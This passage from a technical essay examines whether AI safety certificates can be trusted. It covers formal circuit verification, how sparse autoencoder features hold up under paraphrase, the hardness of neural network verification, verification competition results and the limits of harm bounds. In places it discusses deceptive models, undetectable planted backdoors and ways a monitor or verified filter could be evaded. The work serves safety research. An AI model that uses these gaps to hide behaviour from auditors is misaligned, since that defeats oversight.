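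Developers can make such overlap less likely. Anthropic's sketch never uses the features in training, partly so that they remain an independent check on whether the training worked. Internal evidence also has a clear advantage over another behavioural test, because a probe might still detect that a model has recognised a test, or is being deceptive, when its answer is harmless. Anthropic's steering experiment has less of this advantage because researchers judge its result from the model's behaviour.

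To measure the overlap, researchers could run both checks on the same set of model organisms and count how many get past both. By the 3/n rule, about 300 independently drawn organisms with no joint misses would show, with 95% confidence, that the joint miss rate was below 1%. That result would hold only for the kinds of misalignment the researchers had built. Without this measurement, a developer whose checks each miss 10% can claim only that the pair misses at most 10%, not 1%.

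## Whether the explanation matches the network

Running two checks on the same model organisms shows how often both fail, but not why. A check that uses a model's internals may fail because the explanation behind it doesn't match the network. Such a mismatch weakens one step of the argument in a safety case, but it can make a certified claim false if the certificate rests on the explanation alone.

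Some interpretability researchers want to certify statements about a model's internals directly, such as "this circuit cannot activate feature F on domain D". An engineer who had traced a failure to one mechanism could then change it and prove that the failure no longer occurs anywhere in D.

Researchers usually derive such statements from a simplified version of the network, such as a circuit or a replacement network. Let E(x) be a quantity calculated from the explanation, such as the strength of F on input x, and let N(x) be the same quantity in the network. Then

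$$E(x) \le s \;\text{ and }\; |E(x)-N(x)| \le \delta \;\text{ for every } x \in D \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N(x) \le s+\delta \;\text{ for every } x \in D$$

Both conditions have to hold on the whole domain. If researchers checked the match only on a sample, N may exceed the limit on inputs they did not test.

### Circuits that provably agree with their network

Researchers normally test a circuit by ablation on sample inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Hadad, Katz and Bassan, replaces sampling with a neural network verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's outputs over a continuous region of inputs.

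The researchers define two kinds of agreement. For the first, they surround each of several reference inputs with a small ball of altered inputs and fix every component outside the circuit C to a constant value. The circuit is *input-robust* if, for every input z in the balls,

$$\lVert f_C(z \mid \bar C=\alpha) - f_G(z)\rVert \le \delta$$

Here f_G is the full network, f_C is the circuit, and α holds the constants for the outside components C̄.

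The choice of constants is a weak point. Setting the outside components to zero may create activations that the network never has, and setting them to their averages tests only one possibility. A circuit is *patching-robust* if it passes a test that lets them vary. The reference input x stays fixed, while the outside components take any values that they could have on some input in a chosen region:

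$$\lVert f_C(x \mid \bar C=\alpha) - f_G(x)\rVert \le \delta \quad\text{for every reachable } \alpha$$

This resembles the pessimal ablation in compact proofs, but the outside components can take only values that they reach on inputs in that region.

A verifier normally analyses one network, so the researchers combine a copy of the circuit and the full network into a single network with two sets of outputs. Both parts receive the same input, and the verifier tries to prove that their outputs never differ by more than δ. To test patching, the circuit instead processes x while the full network processes another input and supplies the activations for components outside the circuit.

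The algorithm finds a circuit by starting with the whole network and trying to remove one component at a time. It keeps a removal only if the verifier can still prove that the circuit agrees with the network. The table compares the resulting input-robust circuits with those the same algorithm finds when it checks agreement on samples instead of using a verifier.

| Images | Sampled circuits that are robust | Average size, sampled | Average size, verified | Time per verified circuit |
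|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the verified circuits were robust, and they were only slightly larger than the sampled ones. Each sampled circuit took less than a third of a second to find, but most of them disagreed with the network on some input close to the ones they had passed on. The results for patching were similar. Of the circuits found by setting outside components to zero or to their averages, 33% to 63% were patching-robust.

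These experiments all use small vision models. A ball around an image contains other images, because pixel brightness can vary continuously. Text consists of separate tokens, so most points in a ball around a sentence's vectors don't correspond to any sentence.

### Grades of minimality

Small circuits are easier to read, but a search that removes one component at a time can stop too early. The researchers illustrate this with a toy circuit that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

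- v₁ outputs x₂.
- v₂ and v₃ both output x₁.
- v₄ and v₅ both output x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.
- v₆ always outputs 0.

The circuit combines all six with XOR, and the result always equals x₂.

| Grade | What must break the circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
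| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | The same, and no working circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The locally minimal example fails the stricter tests because v₂ and v₃ cancel each other. Removing either one breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves v₁, which gives the right answer on its own.

The one-at-a-time search always reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding components can never break a working circuit. In the toy example, adding v₂ to v₁ does break the circuit. The researchers prove that adding components can never break a working circuit if "working" requires being both input-robust and patching-robust, the patching region includes the input region, and the network's possible activations can occur in any combination.

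Finding the smallest circuit is harder. One approach is to search for *blocking sets*, groups of components from which every working circuit must include at least one. The smallest selection that includes a member of every blocking set is a cardinally minimal circuit. In the experiments, blocking sets of up to three components gave a lower limit on circuit size, and some circuits from the simple search were that size.

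Minimality does not single out one explanation. The five subset-minimal circuits in the toy example are v₁ alone and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. The smallest is the easiest to read, but the components it leaves out are also active in the full circuit, where their effects cancel out.

### Circuits that depend on the examples

A circuit also depends on the examples that researchers use to find it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, cite evidence that a circuit can change markedly when someone paraphrases the prompts that define the behaviour. They certify each component against such changes:

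1. Delete each example with probability p and run any circuit-finding algorithm on the rest.
2. Repeat this many times and record how often the algorithm includes each component.
3. Certify a component as part of the circuit if it appears in more than a fraction τ of the runs, and as outside the circuit if it is absent from more than τ. Otherwise, make no claim about it.

Suppose that someone adds, removes or replaces r examples. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes every affected example, and the algorithm then sees the same data as before. The edits can therefore change a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ, and it keeps its majority as long as

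$$\tau-(1-p^r)\ge \tfrac12$$

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, this allows up to five edits. The guarantee holds with a stated confidence because the vote shares are estimates from a limited number of runs.

Anani and colleagues tested the method on vision models and on GPT-2 small, where one task was to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. The certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. But the certificate covers only the stability of the search, so an algorithm that returned the same wrong circuit every time would pass.

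### Features under paraphrase

For larger language models, researchers usually read features from a sparse autoencoder or transcoder. Ladner and Althoff tested whether the same features stay active when the wording changes. In each sentence, they chose a target word with many dictionary senses and compared the 20 most active features at that word before and after paraphrasing. A minor paraphrase replaces one word before the target with a synonym, and a medium one replaces all the content words before it. For a major paraphrase, a language model rewrites the sentence.

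They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. If k of the 20 features survive, the overlap is

$$J=\frac{k}{40-k}$$

so 0.54 means that about 14 features survive and 0.13 means about five. The table gives averages over all layers.

| Model | Replacement network | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
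| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

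In the worst layer of GPT-2, only about two of the autoencoder's top 20 features survived a major paraphrase.

To get these results, Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations for each paraphrase, took the smallest box that contained them all, and searched the box for the point with the least overlap. A box in hundreds of dimensions includes many combinations of activations that no sentence produces. The results describe this box rather than the paraphrases themselves, so they are less alarming than they look.

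In Gemma 2, four of the top eight features at the word "culture" in the sentence "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online" concern biological topics such as cell biology and mould. A search of nearby activations found a point at which all four drop out of the top eight, so an auditor who relied on these features might miss the danger. But the search changed the activations directly and did not find a sentence with this effect.

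### Delta-equivalence

Stable features would not be enough to make an explanation trustworthy. A replacement network that always activated the same harmless features would have perfect overlap, whatever the model was doing. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measure how closely the replacement matches the model. Let H be the box of activations at one layer. The replacement is δ-equivalent to the model on H if, for every h in H,

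$$\lVert h-\mathrm{SAE}(h)\rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad\text{(autoencoder)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(h)-\mathrm{TC}(h)\rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad\text{(transcoder)}$$

The symbol ‖·‖∞ means the largest absolute value of any entry.

Calculating the smallest valid δ is usually infeasible, but it can be bounded from both sides. An attack searches H for the largest disagreement it can find, which gives a lower bound. A verifier propagates the whole box H through the difference between the two networks, which gives an upper bound.

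In layer 1 of GPT-2, the verifier certified a δ below 1 for the autoencoder, which is about how much the model's own activations change between the paraphrases. Both limits rise in later layers, so a loose verifier doesn't fully explain the growing gap. Ladner and Althoff say the later layers are arguably too unfaithful to interpret meaningfully. The gap is generally larger for the transcoder, which has the harder task.

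The same calculations can certify that a feature cannot activate. In GPT-2's autoencoder, feature i is active when wᵢ·h + bᵢ is positive. If the box has centre c and extends a distance rⱼ on either side of it along entry j, the highest value the expression can reach is

$$w_i\cdot c+b_i+\sum_j |w_{ij}|\,r_j$$

If the upper bound on a feature's pre-activation is zero or less over the box, the feature stays off throughout it. In layer 6, an average of 8,433 of the 24,576 features could be active somewhere in the box, so about two thirds were provably off. For major paraphrases in Llama 3.2's first layer, the box was so wide that the verifier could not determine whether 131,037 of the 131,072 features would be active. Certifying a particular feature's behavior is therefore possible in a small enough region, but a wide region may allow almost no such certificates.

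### What retraining gained

Ladner and Althoff retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the largest difference the verifier could not rule out. This lowered the certified δ by about 90%, to a median of about 50. It also made the autoencoder easier to read, reducing the active features on an original sentence from 74 to 14.

The bound varied widely across the test sentences and was still above 870 for a quarter of them. Retraining also made the autoencoder reproduce ordinary activations less accurately, which raised the median bound from 11 to 30 in boxes that extend only 0.01 in each direction.

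Even after retraining, only two or three of the top 20 features provably stayed in the top 20. A feature passes this test if fewer than 20 others could outrank it. The test compares the feature's lowest value in the box with each other feature's highest value there. These values may occur at different points, so more features may stay in the top 20 than the test can prove.

All these guarantees depend on the boxes, which Ladner and Althoff built separately at each layer from sampled activations. An end-to-end proof would start with every allowed version of the prompt and follow that set through the network. They propose to do this one block at a time, proving that the outputs of each block fall inside the box assumed for the next. At layer 6, the box is about five times too small for this, so they have no end-to-end result.

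### When the model itself changes

When a text is paraphrased, the list of features may change because the explanation is unstable or because the model's computation has changed. GPT-2's most probable next token changed on 21% of minor paraphrases, and a faithful explanation should change when the computation does. Some of the instability may also come from the paraphrases, because a dictionary synonym doesn't always fit the sentence.

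Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number of retained features to the model, because the retrained autoencoder matches the model more closely. This is plausible but hard to establish from these figures. The next token stayed the same on the other 79% of paraphrases, but the model may have computed it differently. A better test would measure overlap only on paraphrases that leave both the output and the activations nearly unchanged. If the top features still changed, the cause would be the replacement network.

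### Many explanations for one network

An explanation can pass every test even when other explanations that contradict it pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and calculated the XOR of two inputs. It contained 85 circuits that each calculated XOR perfectly. The neurons of each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 interpretations.

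They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places where the network might implement them. A place counted as a match if changing the neurons there always had the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation, and choosing the simplest did not narrow the candidates to one.

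Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks and that larger models may behave differently. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations for each gate, at least up to four gates, which gives some reason to hope that larger models do differ. But a larger network that tells a handwritten 0 from a 1 had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

They also consider a pragmatic reply, that an explanation needs only to help people predict and control a model. Whether that is enough for a certificate depends on what it claims. All 85 circuits give the same outputs on the tested inputs, so any of them could support a claim about those outputs. But explanations that agree on outputs can disagree about intermediate steps. One way to calculate XOR is "x₁ or x₂, but not both", which needs a step that detects when both inputs are 1. Another is "x₁ without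 x₂, or x₂ without x₁", which has no such step. A claim that the network never detects when both inputs are 1 would be false under the first explanation and true under the second.

Replacement networks have a similar problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with the closest feature in the other, and counted it as shared if the two pointed in nearly the same direction. The autoencoders shared 42% of their features for Pythia 160M, a small open model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B.

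Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent than the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of features active, so the result depends partly on design. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features that the model uses. The evidence for a certificate that feature F stays off therefore has to include the exact autoencoder, because an auditor who trained another one might find no feature F in it.

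Good scores for the features' labels are also not enough to show that an explanation matches the network. Developers often grade a label by giving it to a language model and asking which pieces of text activate the feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on ordinary Pythia models and on versions with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the two sets of autoencoders got similar scores for their labels and for how well they reproduced the activations.

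The features of trained models may still be meaningful. The gap between trained and random versions was larger in small models. In deeper layers of trained models, features also responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts. Most features in random models still responded to only one or a few tokens. An autoencoder may describe a random network faithfully, because such a network still passes on some of the structure of the text. But a label can score well without identifying anything the model learned, so a high average score is weak evidence that a feature called "deception" tracks deception.

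### What a faithful explanation can leave out

A replacement network can match a model closely and still miss the feature that matters. If a dangerous plan changes each entry of the residual stream by at most 0.5, an autoencoder that omits the plan could still be δ-equivalent to the model with δ = 1. The model's later layers might amplify the plan until it determines the output.

Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that a faithful replacement may be incomplete. They suggest that if δ stays large despite retraining, the autoencoder may have too few features. This check would reveal only large omissions. Paulo and Belrose found that many features that appeared in only one autoencoder had clear meanings, so any single autoencoder probably misses some meaningful features.

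A certificate that F stays off can therefore be true without ruling out the danger. The autoencoder calculates F from the model's activations, so the certificate states a fact about the model. But the model may represent the same concept in a direction for which this autoencoder has no feature, or spread it over several features with harmless labels. To conclude that the model isn't planning anything harmful, an auditor would also need evidence that every harmful plan activates F. Anthropic's safety case sketch assumes this kind of coverage for its features of high concern.

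An input-robust circuit can also be incomplete. It gives nearly the same outputs as the network on its domain, but the network may contain a second mechanism that becomes active only outside that domain, such as a backdoor with a rare trigger.

### Proofs that include their own error

Compact proofs address much of this by including an explicit error term for everything the explanation leaves out, so the explanation need not be perfect or unique. Two researchers could start from different circuits among the 85 for XOR and both prove valid bounds on the network's accuracy. An auditor would only have to check the proofs, not decide which circuit was the real one.

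The reply also covers incomplete explanations, if the property concerns the model's outputs. Suppose researchers missed a circuit that produces dangerous outputs on some input in the domain. A valid error term has to be large enough to allow for those outputs, so the proof cannot show that the model is safe on that input. The researchers might never learn what they missed, but they would not issue a false certificate.

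This protection requires a proved limit on the error across the whole domain, but many methods only measure the error on a sample. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) and *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) both base their certificates on a proxy built with an autoencoder. In the first paper, the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the model's activations at one layer. Both papers use generalisation bounds, which limit a model's average error on new text from the same source. To apply such a bound to the original model, researchers must add the gap between the model and the proxy. If they estimate that gap from samples, the result is only a statistical bound on average behaviour.

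The error bound also has to be small enough to be useful. After retraining, the median certified δ for GPT-2's layer 6 was about 50. If six later layers could each double a difference, an error of 50 could grow to 3,200 by the end. By the same reasoning as in the proofs about groups, the model's preferred token would then need a lead of more than 6,400 before anyone could certify it. Real layers may magnify errors much less, but the certificate would need a proof that they do.

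An error term is less useful for claims about the network's internals. It can bound how far an activation differs from its reconstruction, because both are lists of numbers. No comparable number bounds how far the concept that activates a feature differs from the feature's label, such as "deception", so an auditor has to judge the label from other evidence.

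## Whether checking is feasible at the size of a language model

Certified circuits and valid error terms both need a limit that holds for every input in the domain. A neural network verifier looks for such limits automatically. Given a network, a set of inputs and a description of unsafe outputs, it tries to find an input in the set that leads to an unsafe output, or to prove that there is none.

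### Bounding a network layer by layer

A verifier starts with the range of each input, works out the range of values that each neuron in the first layer can take, and uses those ranges to bound the next layer. Consider a network with one input x, which lies between −1 and 1, and two neurons a and b:

$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\qquad b=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),\qquad y=a+b$$

Suppose that outputs above 1.5 are unsafe. The neurons a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so adding their ranges gives y an upper bound of 2, which exceeds 1.5, and the proof fails. The true maximum is 1, because a is positive only when x is positive and b only when x is negative. Adding the ranges gives 2 because it includes the impossible case where both neurons equal 1.

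We can prove that the network is safe by splitting the input range at 0. If x is between 0 and 1, then b is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, then a is 0 and y is again at most 1. These two cases cover every input.

Better verifiers bound each neuron with a straight line instead of a fixed number. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above (z + 1)/2, so

$$y \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2}+\frac{-x+1}{2} \;=\; 1$$

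The x cancels, so the bound is exact without any splitting. In larger networks the lines don't give exact bounds, so verifiers split the cases where the bounds are too loose and compute the bounds again, a method called branch and bound.

The number of cases to check can double with each neuron whose input could be positive or negative, so 300 such neurons could mean 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers usually need far fewer, because many neurons' inputs stay on one side of zero throughout a small region of model inputs. But GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons at every token position. Its activation function is also curved, so splitting into cases tightens the bounds without making them exact.

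### What worst-case hardness implies

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a modern verifier's worst-case running time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

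The hard cases include networks that encode logic puzzles, and an annual verification competition uses some of these networks as tests. Each test network has only one hidden layer, and its puzzle is to determine whether some assignment of true and false to as many as 100 variables satisfies a list of conditions. A verifier that was fast on every small network would also solve all such puzzles quickly.

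The theorem implies that any verifier will be slow on some networks (unless P = NP), but it does not show whether a particular trained model is one of them. Only experiments or an analysis of that model can settle the question.

A verifier can also justify its answer more easily when a network is unsafe than when it is safe. One bad input shows that a network is unsafe, and anyone can run the network to check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) points out that a method for writing a reasonably short proof for every safe network would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open problem in mathematics, and that such a method may be impossible. Particular networks can still have short proofs. Gross and colleagues found one for the Max-of-4 network by studying how it worked.

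Finding a circuit can be as hard as verifying one. Adolfi and colleagues (2025) showed that many versions of the task are intractable in the worst case. Their easiest target is a quasi-minimal circuit, which needs only one component whose removal breaks it. Binary search can find such a circuit. If the components are deleted in a fixed order, the circuit works when none are gone and fails when all are, so repeatedly halving the range leads to a point where one more deletion breaks it. For 1,000 components, this takes about ten checks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that finding a locally minimal circuit, which breaks if any single component is removed, can take on the order of a million. Each check may itself be a hard verification problem.

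### Models that someone has tampered with

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant behaviours that no efficient method can find. This rules out an efficient test that reliably separates tampered models from clean ones regardless of their source.

The result also limits what honest developers can prove. An efficient method that never issues a false certificate can certify only a tiny fraction of the clean models in this setting as free of planted behaviour. If it could certify more, it would work as a detector, because it would certify clean models but never tampered ones, and the result rules out efficient detectors.

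Certificates remain possible when the training is known or constrained. If a developer fixes the code, the data and a source of random numbers that nobody can manipulate, an auditor can repeat the training and check whether it produces the same weights. A match would show that nobody altered the weights after training, though the model could still have learned something harmful from the data. A developer could also restrict training to networks that a verifier can check.

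### What the competitions show

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with 25 benchmarks, each a set of related queries. Time limits vary, but those within a benchmark can total at most six hours, which allows, for example, 100 queries of 3.6 minutes each. The winner was α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors.

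It won again in 2026, against 12 other tools on 30 benchmarks, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The table lists some of the 2026 benchmarks, though the tools may not have solved every query in them.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs covered by one query | Property | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
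| Controllers with safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | Every state in a bounded space of 2–6 dimensions | The system stays within its safety constraints | About 1.5 minutes |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | A box around variants of one sentence | Every point gets the right class | 20 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | The turn advice meets a stated rule | 116 seconds |
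| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | One image, with each colour value shifted by up to 1/255 | The label stays the same | 100 seconds |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | One image, with changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | The label stays the same | 20 minutes on average |

In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding violations of 1,182. This rate depends heavily on which problems people submitted. Almost a third of the queries concerned the sentence classifiers, which have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons.

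The competition shows that the number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard a network is to check. VGG-16 has more parameters than GPT-2 small, but each query about it covers changes to just one image. The controllers must be safe in every state, but they have at most a few thousand parameters and six inputs. By comparison, GPT-2 small receives a 1,000-token prompt as 768,000 numbers.

The sentence classifiers are the closest of these benchmarks to a safety filter for text. A separate language model turns each sentence into a vector, and the query covers a box around the vectors of its paraphrases and misspellings. The data include requests for medical advice and questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. Ladner and colleagues note that a verified classifier could screen inputs for a larger system. But the proof would cover only the small classifier, and an attacker might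 find a rewording whose vector falls outside the box.

### What people have certified for transformers

Attention is difficult to bound because it multiplies uncertain quantities. If a query and a key both equal x, and x lies between −1 and 1, their product is x², which cannot be negative, but a verifier that stores only the two ranges must allow for a product of −1. The softmax then makes each attention weight depend on the scores at every position.

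In 2021 Bonaert and colleagues introduced a way to enclose these steps and used it to certify transformer text classifiers against synonym substitutions. Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) consider the same threat in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, a framework for proving fairness properties. Such certificates cover variations on a particular text.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied similar methods to GPT-2 small. They tried to prove, for instance, that an attention head keeps attending most to the same token when all the input vectors change slightly. Their method uses the fact that attention weights sum to one. Suppose separate bounds put three weights at 0.5–0.7, 0.3–0.5 and 0.2–0.4. Because the lowest values add up to one, the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the first is always the largest. The ranges alone would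 allow the first two to tie at 0.5.

One test covered two heads in GPT-2's first layer that earlier researchers had said detect repeated names. The method allowed each input number to change by up to 0.0005, and it certified one head's main target on all 60 prompts but the other's on only one. Testing single inputs could not show this much. However, a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the regions around the prompts contain no other wording.

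The results for the complete model are also weaker than proofs. Zhang and colleagues approximate several layers at once with a linear function and need a limit on the error this introduces. They estimate the error from samples and double it for GPT-2 as a safety margin. They call the results sound, and a search found no counterexamples, but the worst-case error could still be more than double the sampled estimate. They also have a rigorous formula for limiting the error. On a small test transformer, it gave a limit at least 75 times the sampled estimate, so a strict proof could be much looser.

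The method becomes slow and imprecise as models grow. On GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), it took about 45 minutes per sample and certified 41% of cases, while a search for counterexamples suggested that up to 91% might be certifiable.

Adding up such local results would not produce a claim about all prompts. A certificate that allowed ten choices of word at each of 20 positions would cover 10²⁰ of the roughly 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length, so covering them all would take at least 10⁷⁴ such certificates. A proof that covers every prompt has to use some regularity in how the model computes, as the proofs for Max-of-4 do, and no comparable proof exists for a general-purpose language model.

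### Models built to be checked

Developers could make verification easier by changing the model. The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced layer normalisation with a simpler operation. These models correctly label about 60% of test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

Another approach is certified training, which trains a network both to give the right answers and to keep a verifier's bounds tight. The table shows results that Ladner and colleagues report for two such networks on CIFAR-10. The certified figure is the share of images for which α,β-CROWN could prove, within 1,000 seconds, that no change of up to 2/255 in the colour values would produce a wrong label.

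| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The wider network is more accurate but has a lower certified accuracy. It may still be more robust. If every image whose query ran out of time were safe, its certified accuracy would rise to 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the narrower network. Allowing larger changes lowers accuracy further. With a limit of 8/255, the standard-width network had an ordinary accuracy of 57% and a certified accuracy of 35%.

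In the most direct attempt to build readability into language models, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (November 2025) trained weight-sparse transformers, forcing most of the weights to zero during training so that each neuron had only a few connections. This made the circuits for simple tasks much easier to read, but greater sparsity also made the models less capable. Larger models improved the trade-off, but keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained a challenge. Fewer connections should also make verification easier, since each neuron has fewer inputs that could combine badly, but the paper tests circuits by experiment and does not prove bounds.

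It may take less compute to modify a model that already works. Gross hopes that extra training can suppress structureless noise. Ladner and Althoff retrained only GPT-2's autoencoder, but they suggest also retraining the model's own blocks, each of which is an attention step followed by an MLP.

This matters for their plan to verify a model one block at a time. Let X be the set of allowed inputs, F_k the function that block k computes, and B_k a box of activations after block k. A verifier has to show that

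$$X\subseteq B_0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad F_k(B_{k-1})\subseteq B_k \quad\text{for every block } k$$

The final activations then lie in the last box for every allowed input. Each query covers only part of the model, and the number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of blocks. But a box gives a separate range for each activation and loses information about how the activations are related, as the ranges did in the two-neuron example.

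If a block's outputs don't fit in the next box, Ladner and Althoff propose giving the verifier more time, enlarging the next box or retraining the block. Enlarging a box gives the next block a wider range of inputs, so its outputs may no longer fit either. Retraining could make the outputs vary less, which would help with every later block too. But it could also make the model perform worse, and Ladner and Althoff leave open how to avoid this. A developer would have to accept any loss in performance before knowing whether the full proof would succeed. For now, the boxes cover only rewordings of one sentence.

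### Proofs written by AI

Verifiers are complicated programs and sometimes give wrong answers. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives only 10 for a correct one. Even so, eight of the 13 tools in 2026 had at least one answer marked as incorrect or missing its counterexample. One tool had 955 such answers, partly because of a late bug in how it reported counterexamples. Rounding errors are another problem, as they are for compact proofs.

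If a verifier writes out a proof, people need to verify only the small program that checks it, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains. For the two-neuron network, the proof would split x at zero and derive a contradiction in each half. In the positive half, y = x and x ≤ 1, so assuming y > 1.5 leads to 1 > 1.5. Proofs for larger networks have the same form, a tree of cases with a combination of inequalities at the end of each branch. Marabou is one of the verifiers that can produce such proofs, and its checker does this arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a version of that checker with formal guarantees.

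The competition does not yet require a tool to supply a proof when it reports that a property holds, though the organisers name this as a long-term goal. An outsider therefore has to trust the tool's result or run another verifier.

The proofs can also be enormous. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports a method that reduces their size by 37–82% on average and the time to check them by 30–88%. This helps, but if each additional split doubles the proof, an 82% reduction offsets only two or three more splits.

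AI is already making verifiers easier to write. A team at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to create Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months. It settled 3,108 queries in the main track, only 56 fewer than the winner, and had no answers marked incorrect. Ladner and Althoff used AI tools to write their mathematical proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. Gu, Singh and Singh investigate whether language models can write provably sound bounding rules, which a verifier needs for each kind of operation in a network.

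These uses make proofs easier to find. An AI system could also try many ways of splitting the cases, or look for a regularity in the weights that lets one argument cover millions of cases. A proof checker would reject any invalid proof the system produced.

The time needed to check a proof depends on its length, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote it. A checker that handled a million cases per second would take nearly 12 days to check a trillion. AI can reduce this time only by finding a shorter proof, and some true properties may not have one. If the safety of a deployed language model is such a property, a better AI prover would save people the work of searching for a proof, but the proof would still be too long to check.

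## Whether the certified property covers the harm

If someone finds a short proof and a checker accepts it, the certificate is correct. But people can still get hurt if the certified property doesn't cover the harm they care about, or if they use the model outside the conditions the certificate specifies.

### Three terms in the harm rate

Take a certificate that limits how often a fixed classifier flags a model's replies to prompts from a distribution P. Real prompts follow a different distribution, Q. Let F be the event that the classifier flags a reply, and H the event that the reply causes harm. The classifier either flags a harmful reply or misses it, so

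$$P(H)\;\le\;P(F)+P(H\text{ and not }F)$$

Getting from P to Q takes the total variation distance, TV(P, Q), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Harm is one such event, so its probability under Q can exceed its probability under P by at most this distance. Together, the two steps give

$$Q(H)\;\le\;P(F)+P(H\text{ and not }F)+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

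The table works this out with illustrative values for a service that sends a billion replies a day.

| Term | Value | Harmful replies allowed per day | What could lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, on the certified distribution | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | A tighter certificate |
| Harmful but unflagged | 10⁻⁴ | 100,000 | A better classifier |
| Distance between certified and real prompts | 0.01 | 10,000,000 | Test prompts closer to real use |

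The terms add up to 0.010101, or about one reply in 99. The certificate controls only the first and smallest term, which makes up a ten-thousandth of the total. A perfect certificate, with no flagged replies, would lower the bound from 0.010101 to 0.0101.

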